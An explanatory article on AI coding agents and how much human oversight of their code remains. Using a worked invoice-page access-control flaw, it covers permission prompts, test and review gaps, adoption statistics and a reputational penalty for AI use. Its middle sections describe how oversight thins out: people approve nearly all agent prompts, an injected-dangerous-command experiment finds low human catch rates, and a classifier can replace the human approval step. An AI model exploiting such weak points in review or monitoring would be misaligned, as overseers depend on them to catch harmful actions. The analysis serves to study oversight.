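# How professional norms around AI coding assistants shifted, and what human oversight remains

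## Where can a person check AI-written code before it ships?

AI coding assistants use language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text and code, to write or change software. Between 2022 and 2026, their use went from a suspect habit to an ordinary and often expected part of a programmer's job. Software teams already ran tests, scanned code for known faults and had a colleague review each change to catch mistakes before they reached users. These practices developed when a person had written the code and could usually explain why each line was there. An assistant can produce a working change that nobody has thought through line by line. How much human oversight remains depends on when a person checks the code and what they can see at that point.

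### Completion, chat and agents

The first AI coding assistants offered code completion. As a developer types, a tool such as the early GitHub Copilot suggests the rest of the line or the next several lines, and the developer presses a key to accept. Each suggestion is small and appears where the code will go, while the developer is already thinking about that part of the program.

Chat assistants work in a separate window. The developer describes a problem, gets back a block of code with an explanation, and pastes the code in. There is more to read at once, but the developer still knows which files have changed because they pasted the code by hand.

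A coding agent takes over that job too. It carries out a task over many steps, searching and editing files, running commands and reacting to errors. Agents have spread quickly since 2025. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can also open a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others examine before it joins the shared code. The developer may not see the code until the end, and then mostly as a diff, a display of the lines added and removed, perhaps across a dozen files.

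AI-written code is code that a model produced in substantial part, no matter who submits it. The boundary is blurry. Reviewers can rarely tell which lines came from a model. Rahman and colleagues count a pull request as human-authored if a person remained the main decision-maker, even with AI help.

### An invoice page with one condition missing

Suppose a developer at a subscription company asks an agent to add a page where customers can download their invoices. The agent writes something like this:

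```
download_invoice(number):
    require_login()
    invoice = find_invoice(id = number)
    send_pdf(invoice)
```

Every line works, but the code takes the invoice number from the web address and never checks whose invoice it is. A customer whose invoice is number 1041 can type 1042 and receive somebody else's. Adding one condition to the third line would fix this by limiting the search to invoices that belong to the logged-in user's account.

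*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same page to introduce broken access control, the family of faults in which software lets people reach things they have no right to. So does MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in the standard public catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE's example website shows each user only their own invoices, so ordinary clicking never reveals the problem. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint advisory by US and Australian security agencies, lists a real case from 2019 that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files.

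A person or an automated check could stop the page at several points between the developer's request and its release to customers. The developer supervises the agent, looks over the result and submits a pull request. Tests and scanners run on it, and a colleague reviews it. Someone merges it into the shared code, and someone approves its deployment.

### Accepting, permitting and self-review

With a completion tool, a developer can first check the code when deciding whether to accept a suggestion. Comparing the suggestion with what they were about to write is a decent way to notice a wrong variable or a call to the wrong function. A missing condition is harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks out of place.

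Agents replace that keystroke with permission prompts, requests for approval before the agent edits a file or runs a command. A prompt gives the developer a chance to stop a harmful action, such as deleting a database or reading a file of passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that such actions may leave no trace in the finished code. How much the developer can judge depends on what the prompt displays. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts for file edits come with a diff, while most prompts in working products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. For the invoice page, an edit prompt would show the developer the faulty lines, while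 a prompt to run the tests would show a harmless command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in a mock environment, so the 13.6% may understate the care people take at work. Still, practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

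On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its plans, so for many users a person no longer checks at this point unless they choose to. The classifier would not have helped with the invoices, because it targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's environment, and writing an incomplete page is none of these.

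The next check is self-review, which the developer does before submitting. Developers have an advantage over later reviewers because they know what they asked for. Of the 203 agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements and 56% said they inspected diffs. But the requirement here was that customers can download their invoices. The developer logs in, clicks, gets an invoice, and the requirement looks satisfied. The word "their" implied that customers could download only their own invoices, but nobody spelled out that rule.

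### Tests and static analysis

An automatic test is a short program that runs the code and compares the result with an expected one. Tests are good at catching crashes, wrong results and changes that break something that used to work, as long as somebody wrote a test for that behaviour. For the invoice page, the agent writes a test that logs in as a customer, requests that customer's own invoice and expects a PDF. This test passes whether or not the code includes the ownership condition.

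The missing test needs two customer accounts. Y-Security's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References* (2024), a guide for security testers, recommends using at least two users who own different objects and trying to reach one user's objects from the other's account. Here, the tester would log in as the owner of invoice 1041, request another customer's invoice, 1042, and expect a refusal. An agent that writes both the page and its tests can leave the ownership check out of both.

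A person can check a test by breaking the code on purpose. The developer in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) said "I don't trust a test just because it passes", and recreated specific failures to confirm that the matching tests then failed. This method only covers failures that someone has already imagined, so it would miss one customer opening another's invoice if nobody had thought of that.

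Sometimes a person must approve a test run before it starts. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that automatic workflows can have access to secrets, so by default they wait for human approval before running on changes by GitHub's own agent. Administrators can now turn this step off. The approval covers whether the code is safe to run, not whether it is correct.

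Static analysis inspects code for known kinds of fault without running it. It suits faults that look alike everywhere. In an SQL injection, for instance, text typed by a user flows into a database command and alters it. A scanner can trace that flow with a rule written once for a whole programming language. The invoice page has no such flow, and Duarte and colleagues observe that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. A scanner could flag every place where code fetches a record by its number, but it would also flag the places where the code is correct.

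They tested this on 30 published access-control faults in real applications. Two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of them, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings. An AI agent told to audit each application found 3. The same model found 19 when the researchers' system took it through the application one route at a time (a route is an address the application responds to), first working out what each route was supposed to guarantee. A second model confirmed only about half of the system's reports, so a person would still have many to check. The researchers used MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model, and a stronger model might do better without this guidance.

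This result is hard to reconcile with MITRE's entry for the invoice fault, where it rates static analysis as highly effective. In *CWE-862*, which covers authorization checks that are missing altogether, MITRE rates it as limited because tools struggle with custom rules. The two analysers also missed every fault in the invoice category, which made up half of the 30. For this kind of page, the lower rating looks more accurate.

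### Code review and the decision to deploy

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change before it is merged. The reviewer can use knowledge that no general rule contains, such as what the product is for, what customers were promised, and how the rest of the system works. People seem to depend on code review to find faults in business rules. All ten participants in a study reported in *Anota* (2025) relied on manual review for this, and only one had used static analysis.

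However, a diff shows what changed, and the invoice page's flaw is an ownership check that was never added. The reviewer cannot tell from the diff alone that the check is missing. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Suspected Until Inspected* that an application may enforce ownership in a separate service or in a route guard in another file. To be sure, the reviewer has to look beyond the diff.

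When an agent writes the code, a project also needs a rule for who counts as "someone other than its author." Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but if the project requires approvals, theirs does not count and another reviewer must approve it.

Deployment is the last place to check. The person who approves it typically checks that the tests passed, the reviews are in place, and the team can undo the release. Releasing to a few customers first can expose crashes and slow pages, but the invoice page neither crashes nor runs slowly. When a customer requests somebody else's invoice, the server reports success. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes for production infrastructure are high, but that advice concerns what an agent does to live systems, and by this stage the faulty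 page is ordinary merged code.

### What the reviewer has to ask

Yang and colleagues define what a sufficient ownership check must do, and their definition turns easily into questions about the invoice page:

- Does the check apply to the person actually logged in, rather than to a name or number supplied in the request?
- Does it concern this particular invoice?
- If it fails, does the request stop before the PDF goes out?
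- Is the permission strong enough for the action? Permission to view an invoice should not be enough to delete it.

The login line correctly checks who is making the request and blocks anyone who isn't logged in. The page fails because nothing checks whether that person is allowed to see the particular invoice. A reviewer who only asks whether the page is secure will find the login line and may well be satisfied.

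Code can also contain a check that looks right and does nothing. Yang and colleagues found one in a popular business-intelligence platform, on a page for deleting access tokens, the credentials that let other programs connect. The code used a permission library to check whether the user was allowed to delete the token, and refused if not. But it filled in the token's owner with the identity of the user making the request, so every user appeared to own every token and passed the check. When the researchers showed this code to the language model they used and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. A human reviewer could also miss the flaw, since the library, the action and the refusal are all correct. To notice it, the reviewer has to trace where the code got the owner's identity.

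These checks take time, and MITRE warns that manual analysis may not cover enough of the code when time is short. It rates manual analysis as moderately effective for detecting missing authorization and gives its top rating to formal inspection, which can begin with the requirements and the design. Writing "customers may download only invoices from their own account" into the original request would have given the agent a rule to implement, and the same rule could have guided the tests and the review.

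### Approved, read, understood

"Human oversight" can mean three things. A person *approved* a change if they took the step that let it go ahead, such as clicking a button. They *read* it if they went through the changed lines. They *understood* it if they could explain what it does and predict what happens in a case nobody has tried.

Three people might review the invoice page in different ways. One sees that the tests have passed and approves it. Another reads all four lines, finds each of them correct, and approves it too, leaving the same record as the first reviewer. The third asks what happens if a customer types 1042, and sends the page back.

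Approvals are easy to count but are weak evidence that a person read the code. They may not even come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let its AI reviewer approve pull requests, though this is off by default. Written comments are only slightly better evidence. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on most of the agent-authored pull requests they studied, and they counted remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review.

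Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Even among respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a gap small enough to be chance. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the figures may not hold for developers in general.

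Reviewers do seem to know that reading the code is not enough. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have checked a change well enough to approve it. For AI-authored pull requests, 55.2% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-authored ones. These answers don't show how often reviewers actually do this. Even those who do also need to know the product. Someone who can explain every line of the invoice page, but believes that all customers are meant to share invoices, will approve it.

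## How did AI coding tools become a routine part of the job?

When GitHub gave a limited group of developers an early version of Copilot in June 2021, few programmers had established habits around AI coding tools and few employers had rules about them. Our World in Data (2026), a research publication, starts its series on AI use among professional developers at zero in 2020, because the first mainstream coding assistants reached developers in 2021. By the middle of 2026, 90% of professional developers in a large international survey were using coding agents at work at least weekly. Over the same five years, large technology companies went from forbidding outside AI tools to asking about AI use in performance reviews.

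### Autocomplete, a lawsuit and a ban

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store and share code, put Copilot on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month. It said that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview, and that in popular languages such as Python, Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in files where people had it switched on. Many early objections were about where the suggestions came from. Copilot's model had learned from public code, much of it under licences that require credit to the author, and in November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over this.

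OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. Within a week Stack Overflow, the site where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them, had banned answers written with it. The site explained that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but usually looked plausible, and that people could produce them with very little effort. Someone with expertise then had to read each answer closely to find the mistakes, and the site didn't have enough volunteers to do that. The ban didn't stop programmers from asking ChatGPT privately, and many did.

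### The company bans of 2023

Employers first worried about leaks. In February 2023, several large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, restricted ChatGPT at work. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had restricted both ChatGPT and Copilot for some employees.

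Companies had imposed these rules mainly to keep their secrets off other companies' servers, rather than because of concerns about code quality. Vendors responded by selling business versions with promises not to keep customers' code or train models on it. Samsung built its own model, which it presented in November 2023 along with a coding assistant for its staff. A data-protection contract was enough to lift the bans, whereas bans based on code quality would presumably have required evidence that the code had improved or that someone was checking it.

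### Vibe coding

On 2 February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also led AI work at Tesla, described on X a way of programming throwaway weekend projects he called "vibe coding". He asked an AI for changes, accepted all of them ("I don't read the diffs anymore"), and pasted any error messages back in until they went away.

People soon extended "vibe coding" from weekend projects to any programming with AI, which irritated developers who used the tools carefully. One of them, Simon Willison, argued in March 2025 that a developer who has reviewed, tested and understood the code isn't vibe coding, even if a model wrote every line. The distinction matters for oversight because Karpathy had used the term for a way of working that included approving code without reading it. Developers had surely done that before the term existed. Collins Dictionary made "vibe coding" its word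 of the year for 2025.

The tools were changing at the same time. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code later in February, and by May both OpenAI and GitHub offered agents that could turn a written task into a pull request.

### Agents in daily use

Stack Overflow first asked about agents in its 2025 survey, when 31% of respondents used them at work and 14% did so daily. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a smaller survey of 1,100 developers and other working professionals in late April 2026. Of these, 59% used agents and 37% used them daily.

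JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports much higher figures. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used agents at least weekly and 68% daily. A month or two of growth can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Differences in who was surveyed may explain some of it. JetBrains set quotas by region and reweighted its answers to resemble the world's developers, while Stack Overflow's small survey included executives, students and academics. But most of Stack Overflow's respondents were full-stack developers (who build both the parts of an application that users see and the parts they don't), and only 40% of those developers used agents daily. JetBrains also counted agents "in one form or another", whether they ran locally or remotely, and people may disagree about what counts as an agent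 when it is built into their editor.

In Stack Overflow's main 2026 survey, 66% of AI users used coding agents (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). If about 83% of all respondents used AI, then roughly 55% of all respondents used agents, which is close to the April figure. It is therefore safe to say that "more than half" of developers used agents in 2026, but only JetBrains's data support "nearly everyone".

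The agents developers used also changed quickly. JetBrains Research found that 18% of developers used Claude Code at work in January 2026 and 39% did in the May–July survey. Copilot use fell from 29% to 21% in a year. When an employer approved Copilot in 2023, the tool mostly finished lines of code. By 2026, that employer's developers might well be using another company's product to write whole features.

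### Counting the users

Stack Overflow has asked about AI tools in its annual survey since 2023. The share of respondents who use them rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article by the programming training firm Ardan Labs, reports 83% for 2026.

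A higher figure for 2025, 84%, also circulates, but it includes the 5% who planned to use AI tools and didn't yet. *Web Standards and AI-driven development* (Hazaël-Massieux, 2026) gives 84% as the total, though the answers it lists (47% daily, 18% weekly and 14% monthly) add up to 79%.

The step from 79% to 83% is less informative than it looks, because Stack Overflow changed the question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) sets out the differences:

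- From 2023 to 2025 the question was "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" The 2026 version added AI agents and asked about a person's role at work instead of the development process.
- Until 2025 people answered yes or no, with the yes answers split by frequency in the last year. In 2026 they ticked the kinds of tool they used, or ticked that they used none.
- Until 2025 a professional developer was someone who chose the description "a developer by profession". The 2026 survey dropped that question, so Our World in Data counts people who create code as a primary part of their job.

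Someone who writes all their code by hand but uses a chatbot for emails could truthfully answer no in 2025 and yes in 2026. A list of tools may also remind people who would otherwise have said no that they use AI. A student who uses AI only for coursework might switch from yes to no, since the new question is about work. The new definition of a professional could include a scientist who writes code all day but doesn't identify as a developer, and exclude a developer by profession who now mostly manages people. This definition affects only the figures for professionals, not the 44%, 62%, 79% and 83%, which cover all respondents. Our World in Data also warns that people choose to take the survey, and that Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

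The evidence for the rise from 2023 to 2025 is stronger, because the basic question was the same each time and the increase was 35 points. SlashData (2026), a developer market research company, also found that the share of professional developers using AI-assisted tools rose from 61% to 79% over two years. The share who didn't engage with AI in any way fell from 28% in early 2024 to 24% in early 2025, then halved to 12% by early 2026, after agents arrived.

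Some people now spend much of the working day with these tools. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 31% of daily AI users spend four hours or more a day using AI. The survey also reports that 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, but that percentage appears to cover only daily users.

Opinions of AI tools were less favourable in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, even though more people used them. In 2024, 72% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey had a favourable view of the tools and 6% an unfavourable one. These figures were 60% and 20% in 2025, and 62% and 22% in 2026. Some of the shift may come from changes in who answered. Even so, enthusiasm alone is a poor explanation for the growth in use since 2024.

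### How much of the code does AI write?

The best-known company figures come from Google. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, *Fortune*, 2024). In April 2026 Google put the share at 75%, "up from 50% last fall", and said engineers approve the code (Google, 2026). Semafor (2026) reported that Meta was aiming for similar levels by the middle of the year.

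The AI laboratories report higher shares of AI-generated code. *Google says 75 percent of all its new code is ai generated* (2026), a news item reposted on techyes.pages.dev, gives 70% to 90% for Anthropic as of February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that users of its coding agent, Codex, were writing almost all of the company's new code. His claim is slightly different because it could include code those users wrote by hand.

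Several surveys have asked developers instead. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports on more than 1,100 respondents, many of them from the user community of Sonar, which sells tools that check code. The State of Web Dev AI survey had 7,258 respondents, and beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) quotes the organisers' warning that an AI-themed survey probably attracts people who already use AI. beSpacific gives the survey's 2026 average as 56%, while the organisers' own post, *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (2026), gives 54%. JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) uses the same large survey as the company's figures on agents. LeadDev's *Why AI isn't writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) looks at teams rather than individuals.

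| Source | When | What the figure covers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | October 2025 | Code that developers commit, from a survey | 42% |
| Hazaël-Massieux | February 2026 | Commits on GitHub made with Claude Code alone | 4% |
| LeadDev | Published April 2026 | Code produced by teams, from a survey | 25% or less in most teams |
| Google | April 2026 | New code at Google | 75% |
| beSpacific | 2026 | Code that web developers produce, from a survey | 56%, up from 28% in 2025 |
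| JetBrains Research | May–July 2026 | Last month's work code "fully generated by AI agents", by developers' own estimates | 47% |

These percentages count different things and divide them by different totals. Suppose an agent writes 400 lines and saves them as one commit (a recorded set of changes). The developer replaces 100 of those lines, saves a second commit, and submits everything as a single pull request. AI wrote 75% of the finished lines and made 50% of the commits. Someone counting pull requests would record 100%, since the agent produced most of the only one. If asked how much code an agent "fully generated", the developer might reasonably answer none, because they rewrote a quarter of it.

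Google's published figures for AI-written code depend heavily on how the code is counted. In June 2024 its researchers wrote that AI completed half of the characters in the company's code. They divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and hand-typed characters, leaving out pasted text. Four months later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI generated "more than a quarter" of new code. AI use at Google almost certainly did not halve in those months, so the two figures seem to measure different quantities, and plotting them together would wrongly suggest a steep decline.

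Commit counts have a different weakness, since they include only work that can be recognised as the tool's, usually by a signature that the agent adds and developers can switch off. The 4% for Claude Code leaves out code from other assistants and code copied from a chat window. It is also one product's share of everything on GitHub, including the repositories of people who never use AI.

Developers' estimates capture some of what commit counts miss, but they are rough because developers don't keep count of their lines. JetBrains asked respondents what percentage of their code was fully generated by agents, what percentage was written with some AI assistance, and what percentage was written with none. The averages were about 47%, 38% and 27%, which add up to 112%. The total exceeds 100% partly because respondents picked ranges, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the midpoints. JetBrains had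 already excluded the least realistic answers, such as those where even the lowest possible values added up to more than 150%.

When the answers are scaled down to add up to 100%, the agents' share of the code is about 42%. Including code written with some AI assistance raises the figure to about 76%. The same answers can therefore be reported as "less than half" or "three quarters", depending on whether assisted code is counted.

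Developers also vary widely around this average. Only about 22% generated more than 80% of their code with agents, while one in five wrote no code without AI help. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript put the agents' share at 54–55% on average. Those who work mainly in C and C++, which are used for much operating-system and device software, still wrote 38% by hand. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers left the vast majority of their code to agents, about twice the share in Europe. About a quarter of senior developers did so, a higher share than among juniors, which is some evidence against the idea that it is mainly beginners who rely on agents.

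These percentages of AI-written code don't measure how much thought a person put in. The invoice page from the previous section needed only one extra condition to stop customers from seeing each other's bills. If a developer had spent an hour finding the problem and added that condition by hand, AI would still have written nearly all of the page by any of these measures, only slightly less than if nobody had looked at it. Google's statement that engineers approve the code doesn't show how much thought they give it either.

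### From permission to expectation

In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo to staff that made "reflexive AI usage" a baseline expectation. Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why they couldn't do the work with AI. Lütke wrote that employees were welcome to try opting out, but that he didn't think it would work.

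Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, followed three weeks later with a similar memo. It said Duolingo would look for AI use when hiring and reviewing employees, and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. After a public backlash, von Ahn wrote in May that he did not see AI replacing what employees do and that the company was still hiring at the same pace. He softened the message about jobs more than the expectation that employees use AI.

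In June 2025, Business Insider quoted an email in which Julia Liuson, who led Microsoft's developer tools division, told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and that they should consider employees' use of AI when assessing them. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it was also asking its staff to use its own products.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given engineers about a week to start using the company's AI coding tools. He then called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, but he fired others who didn't. Armstrong admitted that the approach was heavy-handed and that some people in the company disliked it.

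Some companies then set numerical targets for AI use. Armstrong wrote in September 2025 that AI was generating around 40% of Coinbase's daily code and that he wanted more than 50% by October, though he added that people needed to review and understand it. In November, Business Insider reported that Meta would judge employees partly on their "AI-driven impact" starting in 2026. Meta also set an internal target for 2026 that 65% of engineers would use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed.

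When an employer sets a target for the percentage of lines written by AI, developers have a reason to ask an agent for edits they could type faster themselves, or to accept a long solution where a short one would do. The percentage then partly reflects the incentive, and outsiders may find it hard to tell how much. Careful reading of code is harder to reward because no equally simple number measures it.

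Managers may also see the tools differently from the people they manage. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 50% of senior executives and 52% of software architects used agents daily, compared with 40% of full-stack developers. Three quarters of the executives disagreed that cost was a barrier. The sample included few executives, so their exact percentages are unreliable, and they may well be using agents to summarise documents rather than change code.

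Hiring practices changed less evenly. In June 2025 the design company Canva announced that it now expected candidates for many engineering jobs to use AI assistants in technical interviews. It had previously asked them not to, but found that many did anyway, and its own engineers used the tools every day. Canva also changed the questions, because an assistant could solve the old ones outright. The new problems were vaguer and let interviewers see how a candidate directed the assistant and dealt with its mistakes. The next month 404 Media reported that Meta was planning coding interviews in which candidates could use AI.

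Other companies wanted proof that applicants could manage without AI. Pichai said in June 2025 that Google would bring back at least one in-person round to make sure candidates had the fundamentals. Anthropic had asked applicants not to use AI assistants while writing their applications. It reversed this in July 2025 and allowed candidates to polish their materials with Claude, but still barred AI from most live interviews. An employer whose staff work with agents all day still has good reason to test whether candidates can read code unaided, because reviewers need that skill when the agent is wrong.

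In its commentary on its 2026 survey, Stack Overflow wrote that everyone "is being asked to get onboard or get left behind". Developers seem to be responding to that pressure. In the survey, 79% wanted to improve their AI skills, while 52% were learning new coding skills.

### Those who still decline

The share of developers who still don't use AI depends on how non-use is defined. SlashData's 12% had no contact with AI of any kind. In Stack Overflow's main 2026 survey, about 17% used no AI tools at work. In its April survey, 21% used neither agents nor other AI tools, up from 14% in the 2025 survey. That increase is weak evidence of growing resistance, because the April sample was small and drawn differently, and the main survey later in the year doesn't support a rise of that size.

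JetBrains Research sorted developers by how they write code and labelled 23% of them "manual coders". This group wrote about 75% of their code without AI. Most still used AI, since agents generated about 10% of their code on average and they had some AI help with another 25%.

Experience had a small effect on whether developers rejected AI tools. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 16.5% of developers with more than ten years of experience neither used AI tools nor planned to, compared with 13.1% of those with five to ten years. Yet in JetBrains' 2026 data, senior developers were among the first to hand most of their code to agents. Long experience may make developers more likely to either avoid AI tools or rely on them heavily. Someone who has maintained a system for fifteen years can judge an agent's work quickly, but may also be able to make a change faster than they can explain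 it to the agent.

People who avoid AI coding tools give mostly practical reasons. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025) covers 24,534 developers surveyed between April and June 2025. Their top concerns were the uneven quality of AI-written code and the tools' weak grasp of complex logic, followed by privacy and security. Developers also worried about losing their own skills and about assistants that don't know a project's context. The survey included both users and non-users, so many people who use the tools share these doubts. Some people also object on principle, for instance to the use of open-source code as training data, the subject of the 2022 lawsuit.

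Until recently, developers who declined to use AI tools because the tools slowed them down had decent evidence. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They mostly used Cursor, an AI-based code editor, with Anthropic's models of the time, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

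In February 2026, METR reported that it had trouble repeating the experiment with newer tools. The design required developers to do a random half of their tasks without AI. Some developers no longer wanted to take part because of this, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but it could not reliably estimate how much with those people and tasks missing.

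## Does using AI harm a developer's reputation?

By 2025 many employers were pushing developers to use AI, but developers also depend on the good opinion of colleagues who review their code and recommend them for projects. If those colleagues think less of developers who use AI, developers have a reason not to mention it, and reviewers may not know that a model wrote the code.

### The same code, with and without AI

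In August 2025 *Harvard Business Review* described research by Phyliss Jia Gai and Jiayi Hou of Peking University and Yanping Tu of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University on a "competence penalty" for using AI. They studied a large Chinese technology company that had installed its own coding assistant, similar to GitHub Copilot, on every work computer. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that only 41% of 28,698 engineers had tried the assistant after a year of promotion. The figure was 43% for men and 31% for women.

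To see whether using the assistant carried a social cost, the researchers asked 1,026 engineers, half of them women, to review some Python code. Everyone saw the same code, but its supposed author was either a man or a woman, who had worked either alone or with AI. Reviewers rated the author's competence on an 11-point scale. Authors who had worked alone averaged 6.80 and those who had used AI averaged 6.18, about 9% less. The size of the drop varied with the author's gender and with whether the reviewer used AI for coding:

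| Author | Reviewers | Drop in competence rating when the author used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 0.62 |
| Men | Everyone | 0.41 |
| Women | Everyone | 0.83 |
| Everyone | AI users | No significant change |
| Everyone | Non-users | 0.90 |
| Women | Male non-users | 1.79 |

In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai says that men's ratings stayed the same when they used AI, but their average rating also fell, though by less than women's. The gender difference is less certain than the penalty itself. If the four groups of reviewers were about equal in size, a gap like the one between 0.41 and 0.83 would appear by chance about one time in eleven if reviewers treated men's and women's AI use alike. Chance is a much poorer explanation for the 1.79-point drop, though that figure comes from one of several subgroups.

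The reviewers didn't think the code was worse when AI had helped. Its average quality rating was 7.02 with AI and 6.90 without, a difference well within what chance could produce. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) says engineers rated the code itself 9% lower, but the 9% drop was in their ratings of the author's competence when AI was mentioned.

Some of this penalty may be reasonable. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, told LeadDev that an engineer who uses AI is less likely to fully understand the code. Writing a working function alone is also better evidence of skill than writing one with help. But neither reason can justify a larger penalty for women, since the code and the supposed help were the same.

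The researchers then asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Among those who expected a high penalty, 33% used AI, compared with 61% of those who expected hardly any. Most engineers weren't very worried, though. On a seven-point scale, women rated the penalty they expected at 1.96 on average and men at 1.75, so fear of being judged can explain only a small part of the gap between men's and women's use. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, suggested to LeadDev that engineers may have found the tool poor or worried about losing their skills.

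### Experiments outside programming

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports a similar penalty among people recruited online, but none of its four experiments was specifically about programmers. In one, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, had help from another source, or worked without help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent. The employee's gender made no difference, unlike in the Chinese experiment. The employee's occupation made no difference either, which is some reason to expect the penalty to apply to programmers.

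Two other results suggest that programmers might face a smaller penalty for using AI. When 1,718 people played hiring managers, those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to choose candidates who used it daily. All participants' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI. Programming is that kind of task, and *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found that people criticised using AI to write code far less than using it for social tasks.

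The raters in these experiments also judged strangers from a few lines of text. Reif told Dolan that the effect may be weaker among people who already work together. But *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that people who looked down on a colleague for depending on AI also gave that colleague less help. Code review is a form of help, so if software teams react similarly, a developer who depends on AI could get less attention from reviewers.

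### Has the penalty gone?

Fewer than half of the Chinese company's engineers had tried its assistant when they judged their colleagues. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, each with a description stating whether AI had assisted with it.

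The researchers found no penalty. Disclosing AI use lowered the author's competence rating by 0.03 on their standardised scale, with a plausible range from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. A penalty as large as the Chinese one would have been about 0.28. Ratings of the code didn't change detectably either.

The reviewers did rate the same code, and its author, higher when the author was listed as a "Principal Engineer" instead of a "Level 1 Engineer". The experiment could therefore detect bias based on who the author was, but the comparison with the AI label isn't quite fair, because the job title appeared at the top of the page beside the author's name and photo, while the AI statement was an ordinary sentence in the description. The researchers never asked participants whether they had noticed the statement, but some had, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI,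 compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

Microsoft sells AI coding tools and expects its staff to use them, so its engineers are an unusually favourable audience. The work was labelled only as AI-assisted, so the result may not extend to developers who hand a whole task to an agent. Still, it fits the earlier finding that reviewers who used AI themselves imposed no penalty. Because so many developers now use agents, I expect most to react more like Microsoft's engineers than like the Chinese company's in 2024.

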